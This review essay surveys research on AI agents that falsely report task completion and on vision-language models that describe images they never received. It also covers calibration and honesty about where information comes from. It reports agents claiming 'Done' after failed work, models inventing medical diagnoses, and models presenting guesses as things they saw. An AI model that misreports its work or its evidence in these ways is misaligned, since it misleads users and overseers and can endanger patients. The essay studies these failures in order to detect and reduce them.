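False reports of success are easier to document than their causes. Nam and colleagues wrote 220 tasks for live websites and listed the facts an agent would need to see in order to justify an answer to each. A judge model, Qwen3-VL-235B, compared the agents' answers with the screenshots they had received. It agreed with human labels 91% of the time. These are the results for the 70 English tasks:

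| Agent | Answer appears to complete the task | Agent also saw the required evidence | Evidence also supports the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 87.1% | 70.0% | 55.7% |
| Claude | 80.0% | 57.1% | 35.7% |
| GPT | 70.0% | 61.4% | 51.4% |

One agent had to find out what the health site WebMD says about burnout. It answered that WebMD recognises burnout as a real medical condition, but it had seen only search results for topics such as "Diabetes Burnout". On Coursera, an agent recommended a data analytics course as suitable for beginners without opening the course page. These are false reports even if the answers are true, because the agents presented general knowledge as something they had found on the site.

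These errors are consistent with a language prior, which is broader than an expectation about what appears together on a screen. Nam and colleagues also acknowledge that the strict criterion can penalise reasonable inference from what the agent saw. Their clearest category is plausible answers given without seeing the required evidence. Three people reviewed all 27 Gemini answers that the judge put in this category, and all three agreed in 25 cases.

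Agents also overstate success when there is no screen to misread. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 69.3% of the unfaithful claims overstated what the agent had achieved. One agent reported "Done" after pushing its changes to the wrong copy of a project. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that the last stages of training may reward agents for appearing to complete the work, without reliably checking that they did. An agent trained this way might report that an order succeeded whether or not it expected to see a thank-you message.

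When an agent falsely reports that it finished a task, the images it already has often show the failure. *RUIBench* (2026), a test of agents that control robots, found that 82.1% of Claude Code's failed attempts and 70.9% of Codex's ended in a claim of completion. A check that used only the final camera frames the agent had received caught 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. In one comparison, telling the agent which individual actions had failed reduced the share of failed attempts that ended in a claim of completion only slightly, from 87.5% to 81.2%.

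However, judging from a screen whether a task is complete can be difficult even for a model used only for that. In *Are We Done Yet?*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2025) had vision-language models judge from screenshots whether 1,260 tasks in macOS applications were complete, and the models were at most 73% accurate. Feeding their verdicts back to the agents still raised the agents' success rate by 27% in relative terms.

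False reports also depend on the agent's circumstances. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) varied whether the assistant could still act and who was responsible for the task, but kept the progress the same. False reports of completion rose in all nine deployments tested, by 9 to 88 percentage points. The assistants may have meant that they had nothing left to do, so the increase doesn't prove that they believed something false about the task.

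*Done, But Not Sure* (2026) describes the same ambiguity in agents that act in a physical or simulated space. Some agents reported success after making no progress. They may have misjudged the situation or reported success as a default way to end the task. In the checkout example, an experimenter could distinguish these explanations by asking the agent what the page shows before asking for its final report. If the agent answers "there is no confirmation message" and then reports a successful order, it has read the page correctly, so a better vision encoder or a weaker co-occurrence prior would not make its report honest.

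## Images that were never supplied, and what makes a report honest

When an assistant describes a photograph, the picture and the model's expectations both shape the answer, and separating them takes careful experiments. Leaving out the picture makes this much easier, because every visual detail in the answer must come from the user's text or from what the model learned in training. With no image, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds. The right response is to say that no image arrived, but models often describe one anyway.

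### Questions with no picture attached

In *Mirage*, a Stanford paper from March 2026, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues call these missing-image answers "mirages". They wrote 200 questions that refer to a picture, ten in each of 20 categories from medicine to street scenes, and sent them to models as text alone. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all from 2025. On average, the models described visual details without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time.

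The details were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 reported kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle, and each listed features that supported its answer. In these cases, the prior seems to spread over many plausible pictures, and the model settles on one and writes details to match, as a captioning model that has already mentioned a sink goes on to place it by the window.

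GPT-5 also acted as the judge. It counted a response as a mirage unless the response mentioned a missing image or showed uncertainty, so general advice that describes no picture could be counted too. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) compared a version of this judge, run on the smaller GPT-4o mini, with human labels. The judge caught 96% of the real cases, but only 48% of the answers it flagged were real cases. The comparison used blank and mismatched images, where the judge also penalises a truthful description of the wrong picture, so the overcount is probably smaller when there is no picture at all.

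The wording of the prompt strongly affects the rates. When Asadi and colleagues added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models' rates rose to between 90% and 100%. A line saying that the message had one attachment also raised them. Both additions imply that an image exists, as does the question about the logo on an absent baseball cap, so the higher rates partly measure deference to the user. The companies' consumer apps flagged missing images more often than the programming interfaces did, until the researchers added the line about an attachment.

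### Better scores from pretending to see

Asadi and colleagues also removed the images from standard benchmarks. GPT-5.1 still answered 44% of the questions correctly on MicroVQA (microscopy; 62% with images), 44% on MedXpertQA-MM (medicine; 66%) and 48% on MMMU-Pro (academic subjects; 76%). Random guessing would score 20% to 25%. The prompts required the model to choose an answer, so the choice is weak evidence of dishonesty, much weaker than describing a microscope slide to justify it.

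Asadi and colleagues then told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked it to guess the answer and write down its reason. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks, and in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects. The drop is odd because the model had no image under either prompt. They suggest that the model can exploit hidden patterns in the questions when it behaves as if it had an image, and reasons more cautiously when it is aware that it is guessing. But the requests to guess and to give a reason could each have changed how it worked through the options. A prompt that only mentioned the missing image would separate these explanations.

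To find out how much a model can infer from the wording of questions, researchers trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat the frontier models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This result is better evidence about the benchmark than about medicine. The model also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones, so a fluent account of what an X-ray shows is no evidence that the model had an X-ray.

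### Why training favours an answer

Ahmed and colleagues trace the problem to the training objective. They compare the best possible model that ignores images with the best possible model that uses them. The gap between their average losses is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{best}} = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

Here *A* is the answer, *Q* the question and *V* the image. *H* is entropy, the average uncertainty that remains, and *I* is the information the image adds once the question is known. Suppose every training question asks whether a kitchen has a sink, and the photograph always settles it. If 80% of the answers are "yes", a model that ignores the photographs has an average loss of 0.50 nats, and one that uses them perfectly has a loss of zero. If 98% are "yes", the model that ignores the photographs has an average loss of only 0.10 nats. So the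 more predictable the answers are, the less a model can lower its training loss by using the image.

Ordinary training data also pair each question with its proper image, so the loss never penalises an answer to a question without one. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model fills this gap by averaging over the images it would expect:

$$p(a \mid q, \varnothing) = \int p(a \mid q, v)\,\hat{p}(v \mid q)\,dv$$

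The symbol ∅ stands for the missing image, and the last factor is the learned probability of each image given the question. If the model were asked for the colour of a sink without being given an image, it would answer based on the kitchens that are likely under that learned probability. This is an assumption about the model's behaviour, not a derived result.

One of their experiments supports the general account. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model from 2025, produced mirages 45% of the time when given blank or unrelated images. After further training on questions with the right images, it did so 96% of the time. But instructing the original model to answer directly also raised the rate, to 90%, so the training may mainly have taught it to give short answers, which leave no room to object to the image.

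*Mirage Probes* describes two ways this can happen. A model may form something like a false picture internally and answer from that, or it may go straight from the question's wording to a likely answer. The evidence comes from pairs of nearly identical questions about the same image, in which one answer resembled what the model wrote without the image and the other didn't. A linear probe on Qwen3-VL-32B's internal state could tell the two apart in 96% of pairs on radiology questions and in 76% to 79% on two other benchmarks. The radiology questions contain few verbal clues, which fits the false-picture explanation, but the probe may be detecting something other than a picture. An answer can also stay the same without the image because the image had confirmed what the model expected.

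### A much lower rate at Carnegie Mellon

In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) repeated the medical part of the Stanford work with three newer models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each time, Vohra told the model that one image was attached and asked for a diagnosis from a chest X-ray, a brain MRI or a picture of a skin mole. Twelve of the 13 versions of the prompt added a description of the patient, such as "I am a 65-year-old white man." Vohra collected 100 responses for each combination of model, image type and prompt version, or 11,700 in total. According to the university's account, *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026), the models invented a diagnosis in 18% of cases.

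The models behind that average differed widely. Vohra's figures imply that GPT-5.4 invented a diagnosis in about 48% of its responses, Claude in about 4% and Gemini in under 1%, so GPT-5.4 accounts for roughly nine in ten of the inventions. Its rate was about 10% when the prompt didn't describe the patient and about 50% when it did, although a patient's age, sex and race reveal nothing about what a missing X-ray would show.

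Several differences could explain why the total is so far below the Stanford figure. Vohra's models had to fill in a form that asked whether an image was present and allowed an empty diagnosis, so declining was easy. They were also newer and answered only medical questions, where developers may have trained them to be careful. The prompt is unlikely to explain the gap, because the line about an attachment had raised the rates at Stanford. Vohra says his rates can't be compared with those of earlier benchmarks.

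The two teams also counted different things. Vohra counted any diagnosis in the form, even if the accompanying text stated that the image was missing. Claude named melanoma in 94 of 100 responses to the prompt about the 65-year-old white man with a mole, and 62 of those 94 included such a statement. The Stanford judge would have passed these 62, but hospital software that reads only the diagnosis field would receive "melanoma". When Vohra replaced "skin mole" with "skin lesion", Claude declined every time, while GPT-5.4 kept its usual answer. Testing only one wording can therefore make one model look much safer than it is, even if it measures another accurately.

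In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) show how much the rate of answering without a suitable image can vary for a single model. They gave 14 models questions with the right image, a black image or an unrelated one. Their headline rates are 72.6% for GPT-5.4 and 57.3% for Claude Opus 4.8, but these are shares of all the questions, including the quarter that had the right image, so a model that always answered would score 75%. Among only the questions with unsuitable images, the rates are 97% and 76%. The rates fell to 24% and 15% when the prompt also asked the models to classify the image. The higher figures come from a judge that looked only for signs of uncertainty, so some of the answers it counted may be accurate descriptions of the wrong picture.

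There is some evidence that models are getting better at handling missing inputs in general. *Honesty & Hallucinations* (2026) lists Anthropic's scores on a test of missing context as 80.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 93.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

### Why invented findings lean towards disease

Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common answers, but diseases combined were far more common, including heart attacks, melanoma and other cancers. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) describes a similar tendency in MedGemma, Google's open medical model. In one skin test, MedGemma failed to abstain in 88% of cases and defaulted to basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer.

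A prior that matched how common diseases are in patients would produce very different answers. Sapio cites an estimate from the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center that fewer than one mole in 10,000 becomes a melanoma. A model that named melanoma at that rate would do so about once in 50 repetitions of the 200-answer experiment, and a model that always chose the most likely diagnosis would never name it. People who send in a picture of a mole have more reason to worry than the average person with a mole, but that is unlikely to explain the difference.

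Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model has learned how often each disease appears in pictures. Doctors and researchers save and publish images that show something noteworthy. Suppose one mole in 10,000 is a melanoma, but a melanoma is 5,000 times as likely as an ordinary mole to end up in a published collection. A third of the published pictures would then show melanomas. A model trained on them could match the frequencies in its training data and still be badly wrong about how common melanoma is among patients. This would be a co-occurrence prior in the ordinary sense, learned from a biased sample. A direct test would compare how often the model invents each diagnosis with how often that diagnosis appears in medical image collections.

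The request may add to the skew, since someone who asks for a "final diagnosis" seems to expect a disease. The skew isn't universal, though. GPT-5 reported no abnormal findings when asked whether a chest X-ray that was never supplied had any.

Vohra found that the invented disease also depends on who the patient is. For young Black patients with a chest X-ray, GPT-5.4 named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, 77% of the time. One of Claude's responses diagnosed "Sarcoidosis (suspected, based on demographics and classic pattern)". Sarcoidosis is more common in Black Americans, and melanoma in older white men, so these shifts could come from real differences in prevalence or, as Vohra also notes, from biased training data. Prevalence could explain the direction of the shifts, but not their size. According to Sapio, the United States has fewer than 200,000 cases of sarcoidosis at any time,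 or fewer than 6 per 10,000 people. Even in a group with ten times that rate, more than 99% of people would not have it.

### When a true statement still misleads

An answer about a missing image can happen to be correct, because the patient may really have the disease that the model named. To see what is wrong with such an answer, suppose a prospective tenant sends a photograph of a kitchen and asks whether there is a sink. The photograph shows the stove, the counter and the window. The kitchen has a sink, but it is behind the photographer. The assistant replies, "Yes, the photo shows a sink."

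The tenant will find a sink in the kitchen, so the reply does no harm this time. But by saying "the photo shows a sink", the assistant claims both that the kitchen has a sink and that it saw the sink. It had no visual evidence of one, so the tenant is right about the kitchen but wrong about where the information came from.

That false belief matters because people give more weight to an observation than to a guess. Suppose the tenant already knows that 80% of such kitchens have a sink, and treats a reported sighting as 20 times as likely if there is a sink as if there isn't. The report then raises the odds of a sink from 4 to 1 to 80 to 1, or about 99%. But the assistant based its reply on the same 80% expectation, so the tenant has counted it twice. The correct probability is still 80%, which means the tenant will be wrong one time in five instead of the expected one time in about 80.

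In a harder case, the photograph shows the sink only as a smudge that the vision encoder doesn't register. If the assistant gives the same reply because kitchens usually have sinks, the reply is true of both the kitchen and the photograph. Only the implied claim that the assistant saw the sink is false, as it would be if the assistant guessed that a picture of Snow White showed seven dwarfs and happened to be right.

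This argument needs a definition of "saw" that doesn't depend on the model having experiences. For practical purposes, we can say the model saw the sink if erasing the part of the image that shows it would have changed the report. Many reports draw on both the image and the prior. Such a report is honest if it claims no more than the image supports.

Ahmed and colleagues describe honesty in its narrowest sense as reporting only what was observed. They say this matters in practice because the person or program that checks a radiology report or an invoice has usually not seen what the model received. If the report doesn't say that the image was missing, the checker has no reason to look for that problem.

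### Intent, inference and human memory

One objection is that a model has no intention to mislead, so an answer about a missing image is an error rather than a deception. That may well be right, but the argument about the tenant doesn't rely on intent. A report, like a label on a jar, can be honest or dishonest whatever its maker was thinking. Intent does matter for explaining why the false answer occurs, and so for how to fix it. OpenAI treats answers about missing images as a form of deception under its own definition.

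Claude's 62 responses about melanoma may not show that a model can recognize that an image is missing and still answer as if it had one, though they look like the best evidence of this. The form asked for the diagnosis before the reasoning, so if Claude filled in the fields in that order, it mentioned the missing image only after it could no longer change its diagnosis of "melanoma". The responses are misleading either way, because the form's first field also stated that an image was present.

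Another objection is that readers expect some inference. The caption "a man waiting for a bus" goes beyond the photograph, which shows only a man standing at a bus stop. Marking every such inference would make descriptions unreadable. But readers can usually follow this kind of inference because the caption or the picture also gives its basis. The tenant's photograph shows no sink, and the assistant doesn't mention in its reply that it was going by kitchens in general.

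A listener's expectations also depend on the request. After GPT-5.1 was told that the images were missing, its guesses were honest, because whoever wrote the prompt knew they were guesses. Without that warning, the same answers would mislead. If the tenant had asked, "Do kitchens like this usually have a sink?", a plain "yes" would also be honest.

People make similar mistakes. In an experiment published in 1981, William Brewer and James Treyens asked people to recall the contents of an office they had been in. Some remembered books or filing cabinets that had not been there. Brewer and Nakamura (1984), in *The Nature and Functions of Schemas*, explain such errors by schemas, general knowledge structures that people build from many similar experiences. Someone who has been in many offices has an office schema that includes books, and this schema, which is very close to a co-occurrence prior,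 can fill gaps in the memory of a particular office.

The comparison shows that filling in what is expected is a normal result of learning from experience, but not that missing-image answers are acceptable. The people in the experiment had been in the room and were working from memory, whereas an assistant with a photograph can still consult it. A missing-image answer is like a detailed description of an office from someone who had never been inside, which most listeners would call dishonest or confused.

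Brewer and Nakamura also argue that schemas can't fully explain memory. People might remember a typewriter because they expect one in an office, but that expectation wouldn't tell them it was an Underwood, so they must also keep some traces of the particular room. An odd, specific detail in someone's recollection is therefore some evidence that they were there. The same detail in a model's answer is much weaker evidence because, as the Texas licence plate shows, a decoder can write specific details about a picture it never received.

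### Accuracy, calibration and truth about the source

A remedy for false reports can succeed or fail by three separate standards. Accuracy is the share of statements that are true. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and results, so that of all the statements made with 80% confidence, about 80% are true. Truth about the source, the mark of an honest report, means never presenting a guess as something seen. The table applies them to four possible replies to the tenant, where the sink is behind the photographer and 80% of such kitchens have one:

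| Reply | Right about the kitchen | Suitable confidence | True about the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The photo shows a sink." | Yes | No | No |
| "I can see what is probably a sink." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "No sink is in view, so there almost certainly isn't one." | No | No | Yes |
| "No sink is in view, but there is probably one outside the frame." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An accurate or well-calibrated report can still be dishonest about where its information came from. The text-only model that beat radiologists had no images, so any visual finding it offered as a reason misrepresented the source of its answer. A model that never received a photograph could give every kitchen an 80% chance of having a sink and be perfectly calibrated if 80% of them had one, but it would be dishonest to present that estimate as something it saw.

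The standards can also conflict. Telling GPT-5.1 that its images were missing made its answers more honest but less accurate, so a developer who selects models by benchmark accuracy alone would choose the version that answers as if it had seen the images. An assistant that declines to answer whenever a photograph is slightly blurred makes few false claims about what it saw, but withholds many true and useful answers.

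Researchers can measure accuracy by comparing answers with an answer key, and calibration by also recording the model's confidence. To test whether a report is true about its source, they have to change the image, for example by erasing the sink to see whether the report changes, or compare answers with and without the image. Comparing answers with and without the image could also serve as a safeguard when the model is in use. A missing image is the easiest of these tests to score, because any detail the model presents as seen must be false about its source. But a model could pass this test just by learning to notice that a message has no attachment, and still report a sink in every photograph of a kitchen.

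## Confidence and signals of uncertainty

Researchers use "confidence" for three measurements. One is the probability the decoder assigns to each word it generates. Another is how often the model repeats an answer when asked several times. The third is the model's own statement of its certainty, such as "I'm 90% sure". When a model reports a sink that isn't in the image, a low value on any of these could be a warning, but a co-occurrence prior can raise all three.

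### Token probability, agreement and stated confidence

In a caption, an object's token probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If "toaster" consists of two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 95%, its probability is 57%. Fieback, Spiegelberg and Gottschalk (2024), in *MetaToken*, also compute the entropy at the object's first token:

$$E = -\frac{1}{\log |V|}\sum_{t \in V} p(t)\log p(t)$$

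Here *V* is the vocabulary and *p*(*t*) is the probability of token *t*. *E* is 0 when one token has all the probability and 1 when all tokens are equally likely. High entropy, like a low token probability, may only mean that the caption could have named several real objects next, a problem that a yes/no question avoids.

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's sampled answers agree in meaning. The experimenter samples several answers, for example ten, groups those with the same meaning and computes the entropy of the group sizes. Seven answers of "sink" and three of "counter" give 0.61 nats, and ten answers of "sink" give zero. For one-word answers, this is little more than a noisy estimate of the token probability. If "yes" has a probability of 95%, all ten samples will be "yes" about 60% of the time, giving an entropy of zero.

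Stated confidence is the only one of the three that a user can get just by asking. But the decoder generates "90%" like any other text, so the number may have little to do with its token probabilities. *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared stated confidence with token probabilities on POPE, a test with questions about random, popular and co-occurring absent objects. With co-occurring objects, the rank correlation between the two was 0.70 for InternVL2-8B, 0.36 for Phi-3.5-vision, 0.11 for Qwen2-VL-7B (all from 2024) and 0.07 for Qwen-VL-Chat (2023). In the first three models it was higher with random objects, at 0.78, 0.55 and 0.26.

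### Calibration error

The standard measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts *n* answers into bins *B* by confidence, then averages the gap between accuracy and confidence in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{k} \frac{|B_k|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_k) - \mathrm{conf}(B_k)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model makes ten claims about objects in a kitchen:

| Confidence | Claims | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
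|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 4 | 67% | 23 points |
| 60% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 10 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.233 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.18. If the model had assigned 60% confidence to every claim, its ECE would be zero, because six of the ten claims are correct, but its confidence scores would be useless for picking out the false ones.

Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct claim has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5, which is also the score of a model that gives every claim 60% confidence. The model in the table scores 0.58.

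Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, measured stated confidence on MMMU-Pro, a set of academic questions with images. Among 2025 models, expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) was 0.05 for o3, 0.17 for o4-mini, 0.32 for GPT-4.1 and 0.50 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Most models were worse calibrated when the same material came as an image instead of text. GPT-4.1's ECE, for example, was 0.22 with images and 0.13 with text. These tests don't isolate questions about objects that are expected in a scene but absent, so we can't infer from o3's low ECE how confident it would be about a missing sink.

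### How an expected object comes to look certain

A tenant's photograph of a kitchen shows no sink, but 80% of such kitchens have one. If a model relies on this base rate when asked about a sink, it gives "yes" a probability of 80%. About eight in ten sampled answers are then "yes", and the model may well state that it is 80% confident. The probability, the sample frequency and the stated confidence agree because they all come from the same base rate, so their agreement adds no evidence that the kitchen has a sink.

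On a test made up only of kitchens without sinks, the same model's calibration error would be 0.80. So, as with the accuracy gap on POPE, a higher error on objects that are expected but absent doesn't prove that a model overweights its prior.

In *NoLan*, Ren and colleagues measured the entropy of LLaVA-1.5's answers with and without the image. On POPE, it averaged 0.65 with the image and 0.69 without, so the image made the model only slightly more certain. On LLaVA-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, the model was more certain without the image (entropy of 3.55, against 4.19 with it). They treat the lower entropy that contrastive decoding produces as a sign of better calibration, but low entropy only means that the probabilities are concentrated on a few words, which may be the wrong ones.

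There is evidence that token uncertainty helps detect falsely reported objects. *First Logit Boosting* (2026) reports that nouns for absent objects have higher entropy on average than nouns for real ones, consistent with what Zhou and colleagues found in MiniGPT-4's descriptions. It also finds much lower entropy for nouns that follow "The" than for nouns that follow other articles, probably because "the" often introduces something the text has already mentioned. Once a caption has mentioned a sink that isn't in the image, "sink" is easy to predict after "The", so a detector should look at the first mention.

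Combining signals can work well. Fieback and colleagues trained a small classifier on token probabilities, entropy, attention to the image and the object's position in the caption. It reached an AUROC of up to 0.92 on captions by four open models from 2023. Some of this performance may come from position alone, since false objects tend to appear late in captions.

### Random and expected absent objects compared

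Zhao and colleagues report the calibration error of stated confidence for each of POPE's three kinds of absent object:

| Model | Random | Popular | Co-occurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 0.070 | 0.133 | 0.185 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 0.180 | 0.377 | 0.379 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.412 | 0.477 | 0.477 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 0.570 | 0.525 | 0.548 |

Only InternVL2 shows the pattern that a co-occurrence prior predicts, with error rising clearly from popular to co-occurring objects. In Phi-3.5 and Qwen2-VL, error rises from random to popular objects and then stays level, so an object's frequency may matter more than the scene. Qwen2-VL's figures are hard to interpret. Zhao and colleagues treat the answer with the higher stated confidence as the model's choice, and by that rule Qwen2-VL was right only 4% to 11% of the time, where random guessing would score 50%. It may often have given both answers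 the same confidence.

They then trained the models on photographs with noise over the object in question, requiring lower stated confidence as the noise increased. InternVL2's error on co-occurring objects fell from 0.185 to 0.129, still about twice its error on random ones (0.064). In Qwen2-VL, noise over the whole picture didn't help. The method may suit half-hidden objects better than missing ones, because a missing sink has no region to cover with noise.

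*SAVOR* (Ding, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes confidence in the reward for reinforcement learning. The main term is a Brier penalty, (*c* − *a*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *a* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The penalty for a false report of a sink is 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.25 at 50%. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the average penalty is lowest, at 0.16, when its stated confidence is 80%. At 100% confidence, the average is 0.20.

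These are the results for InternVL3-8B, a 2025 model, on POPE's co-occurring objects:

| Training | F1 | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1 | 0.175 | 0.645 |
| Preference training (RLHF-V) | 88.7 | 0.258 | 0.605 |
| Reinforcement learning without the confidence reward | 89.2 | 0.272 | 0.588 |
| SAVOR | 91.1 | 0.085 | 0.864 |

Ding and colleagues conclude that ordinary training makes models more accurate but also more overconfident. The figures don't fit the claim about overconfidence. An F1 of 89.2 on a test where half the objects are present implies that at most about 12% of the answers were wrong. Overconfidence can then account for at most 0.12 of the 0.272 calibration error, and the rest would have to come from underconfidence.

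The comparison may also favor SAVOR because the researchers recorded a confidence of 100% whenever an answer didn't state one. This rule would most affect the scores of models that never learned the format. A test that removed only the calibration reward from SAVOR is more convincing. On InternVL3-8B, average F1 on POPE fell only from 92.4 to 91.8, but ECE rose from 0.085 to 0.268, so a model can apparently learn confidence separately from accuracy.

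### When the samples agree on the wrong answer

Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Semantic Entropy*, compared the signals on ordinary questions and on pictures that contradict expectation. A-OKVQA has ordinary questions that need some general knowledge. In VILP, the wording of the question suggests an answer that the picture contradicts. The last set consists of the altered animals, logos and other pictures of Vo and colleagues. The table gives AUROC:

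| Test and model | Stated confidence | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Semantic entropy with image noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.635 | 0.625 | 0.702 | 0.783 |
| A-OKVQA, Gemma3-4B | 0.654 | 0.530 | 0.732 | 0.778 |
| VILP, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.521 | 0.507 | 0.535 | 0.650 |
| VILP, Gemma3-4B | 0.503 | 0.528 | 0.660 | 0.665 |
| Altered pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.722 | 0.537 | 0.728 | 0.826 |
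| Altered pictures, Gemma3-4B | 0.600 | 0.694 | 0.700 | 0.776 |

On VILP, stated confidence and token entropy are close to useless at detecting errors for both models, and semantic entropy is close to useless for Qwen2.5-VL. Most of the signals work much better on the altered pictures, so they can sometimes reveal an error even when the picture conflicts with expectation.

Ta and colleagues examined Qwen2.5-VL's wrong answers on VILP to learn why repeated sampling can fail to reveal uncertainty. When the logit lens showed that the image positions strongly favored particular words, repeated samples mostly agreed on the wrong answer. Sampling varies only the choice of words, so it can't recover uncertainty about the image that is no longer present in the model's internal state.

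Their remedy, shown in the last column, is to ask the question about ten slightly noisy copies of the image. It beats the other signals in every row, but it may partly measure general instability. On A-OKVQA, noise confined to the relevant objects gave an AUROC of 0.79, and noise confined to the rest of the picture still gave 0.75. The method can also miss errors caused by co-occurrence. If a model would report a sink whatever the pixels show, it will report one for all ten copies, so a stable answer can mean either that the visual evidence is strong or that the model didn't use any.

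The same problem appears when the image is more heavily damaged. In *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs* (2026), Du, Wang and colleagues added noise to the part of the picture that held the key evidence, working mainly with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Accuracy fell sharply while confidence stayed almost flat, partly because they define confidence as an average over every token in the response. In a 50-token answer, a drop in the probability of "sink" from 95% to 50% lowers the average log probability by only 0.013. But *MedQ-Deg* (2026) finds a similar pattern in medical images, where the gap between perceived confidence and accuracy grew in all the models tested as image quality fell.

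### Asking about each object separately

A model can also check its own caption one object at a time. In *CLOSE*, Wang and Lai (2026) asked LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) and Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) about objects each had named in its captions, using questions such as "Is there a sink in this image?" and without showing it the caption. The models answered "no" for 44% to 62% of the objects they had wrongly named. The probability of "yes" separated real objects from false ones with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95, far above the figures for VILP, though *CLOSE* used ordinary photographs.

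For the other 38% to 56%, the models said "yes" again, with probabilities that overlapped those of real objects, so no cut-off can separate the two. A strong prior would be expected to show up in these cases, since the scene suggests the object when the model answers the question just as it did when the model wrote the caption. However, Wang and Lai don't sort the objects by how expected they were.

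The confidence scale also differs between models. Rejecting the least certain 35% of objects requires a cut-off of 75% for LLaVA and 99.99% for Qwen3-VL. A "yes" at 99% would be fairly safe from LLaVA but suspect from Qwen3-VL, so users can't interpret a raw probability without knowing the model.

Wang and Lai's system ranks objects by this probability together with a classifier that reads the model's internal state, then treats a chosen share of them as doubtful. In one photograph of a man in a kitchen, LLaVA had added a bowl, a cup and a microwave, and the system caught all three. The system deletes doubtful objects and has the model rewrite the text, but its results also give a rough idea of what would happen if an assistant hedged them. These figures for LLaVA are calculated from the published counts, with each object counted once per image:

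| Share of objects treated as doubtful | Real objects caught by mistake | False objects among those left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 26% |
| 20% | 4% | 13% |
| 30% | 12% | 8% |
| 40% | 22% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 33% | 2.2% |

The first hedges fall mostly on false claims. Raising the share of hedged claims from 40% to 50% puts another tenth of the real objects in doubt and hardly improves the accuracy of the claims left unhedged. Hedging every claim would put all the real objects in doubt without helping the reader identify the false ones.

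### Saying where the doubt comes from

"There may be a sink" could mean that the counter is blurred, that a steel object looks like a sink, or that kitchens usually have one. A bare "80%" also leaves the reason for the uncertainty unclear. "A sink is likely, but that part of the room is not visible" makes clear that the claim rests on expectation and that a photograph from another angle would settle it.

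How an assistant should express uncertainty depends on why the image can't settle the question. The test by He and colleagues includes questions that lack information ("In which city was this photo taken?"), questions of taste, and questions about things that look too alike to tell apart. "I'm not sure" is a fair answer to all of them, but a sharper picture might help only with the last kind. He and colleagues also found that better language models made fewer co-occurrence errors, while speculation depended more on how developers had aligned images with text, so a model that makes fewer co-occurrence errors won't necessarily be better at expressing uncertainty.

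Some training methods come close to labeling which content the model saw and which it inferred. SAVOR attaches a confidence to each phrase that the image could confirm, such as an object or a count. In its first stage, however, a phrase can earn a high score by appearing consistently in five sampled answers, so a sink that the model mentions every time because it expects one would count as well supported. The later reinforcement learning stage compares phrases with annotations and other visual evidence, which should correct some of these errors.

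*VL-Calibration* (2026) trains a model to give one confidence for what it perceived and another for its reasoning, on the grounds that language priors can hide visual uncertainty in a single number. It then combines the two with a harmonic mean, so a visual confidence of 20% and a reasoning confidence of 90% give 33%. Showing the two numbers separately would be more honest. Xuan and colleagues get a similar separation by prompting alone. They ask the model for its visual confidence first and then its overall confidence, and report better calibration than with other prompts.

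A number labelled "visual confidence" may not be based on the image. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-4B and a version of it trained with VL-Calibration on mathematical problems with pictures. They replaced the model's written description of the picture with a different one and asked for its confidence again. The confidence barely changed in about 40% of the original model's cases and in 82% to 90% of the trained model's. The model still had the picture, so it may have had good reason to ignore the replacement description. But hiding all of the model's written reasoning raised its confidence, which is harder to justify.

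In the same experiments, hedges such as "wait" or "let me recheck" appeared in 22.5% of the original model's answers and 57.2% of the trained model's, but neither model's confidence systematically fell after them. In one example, the original model corrected itself six times, gave the wrong answer and still rated its confidence nine out of ten.

### Readers who cannot check the picture

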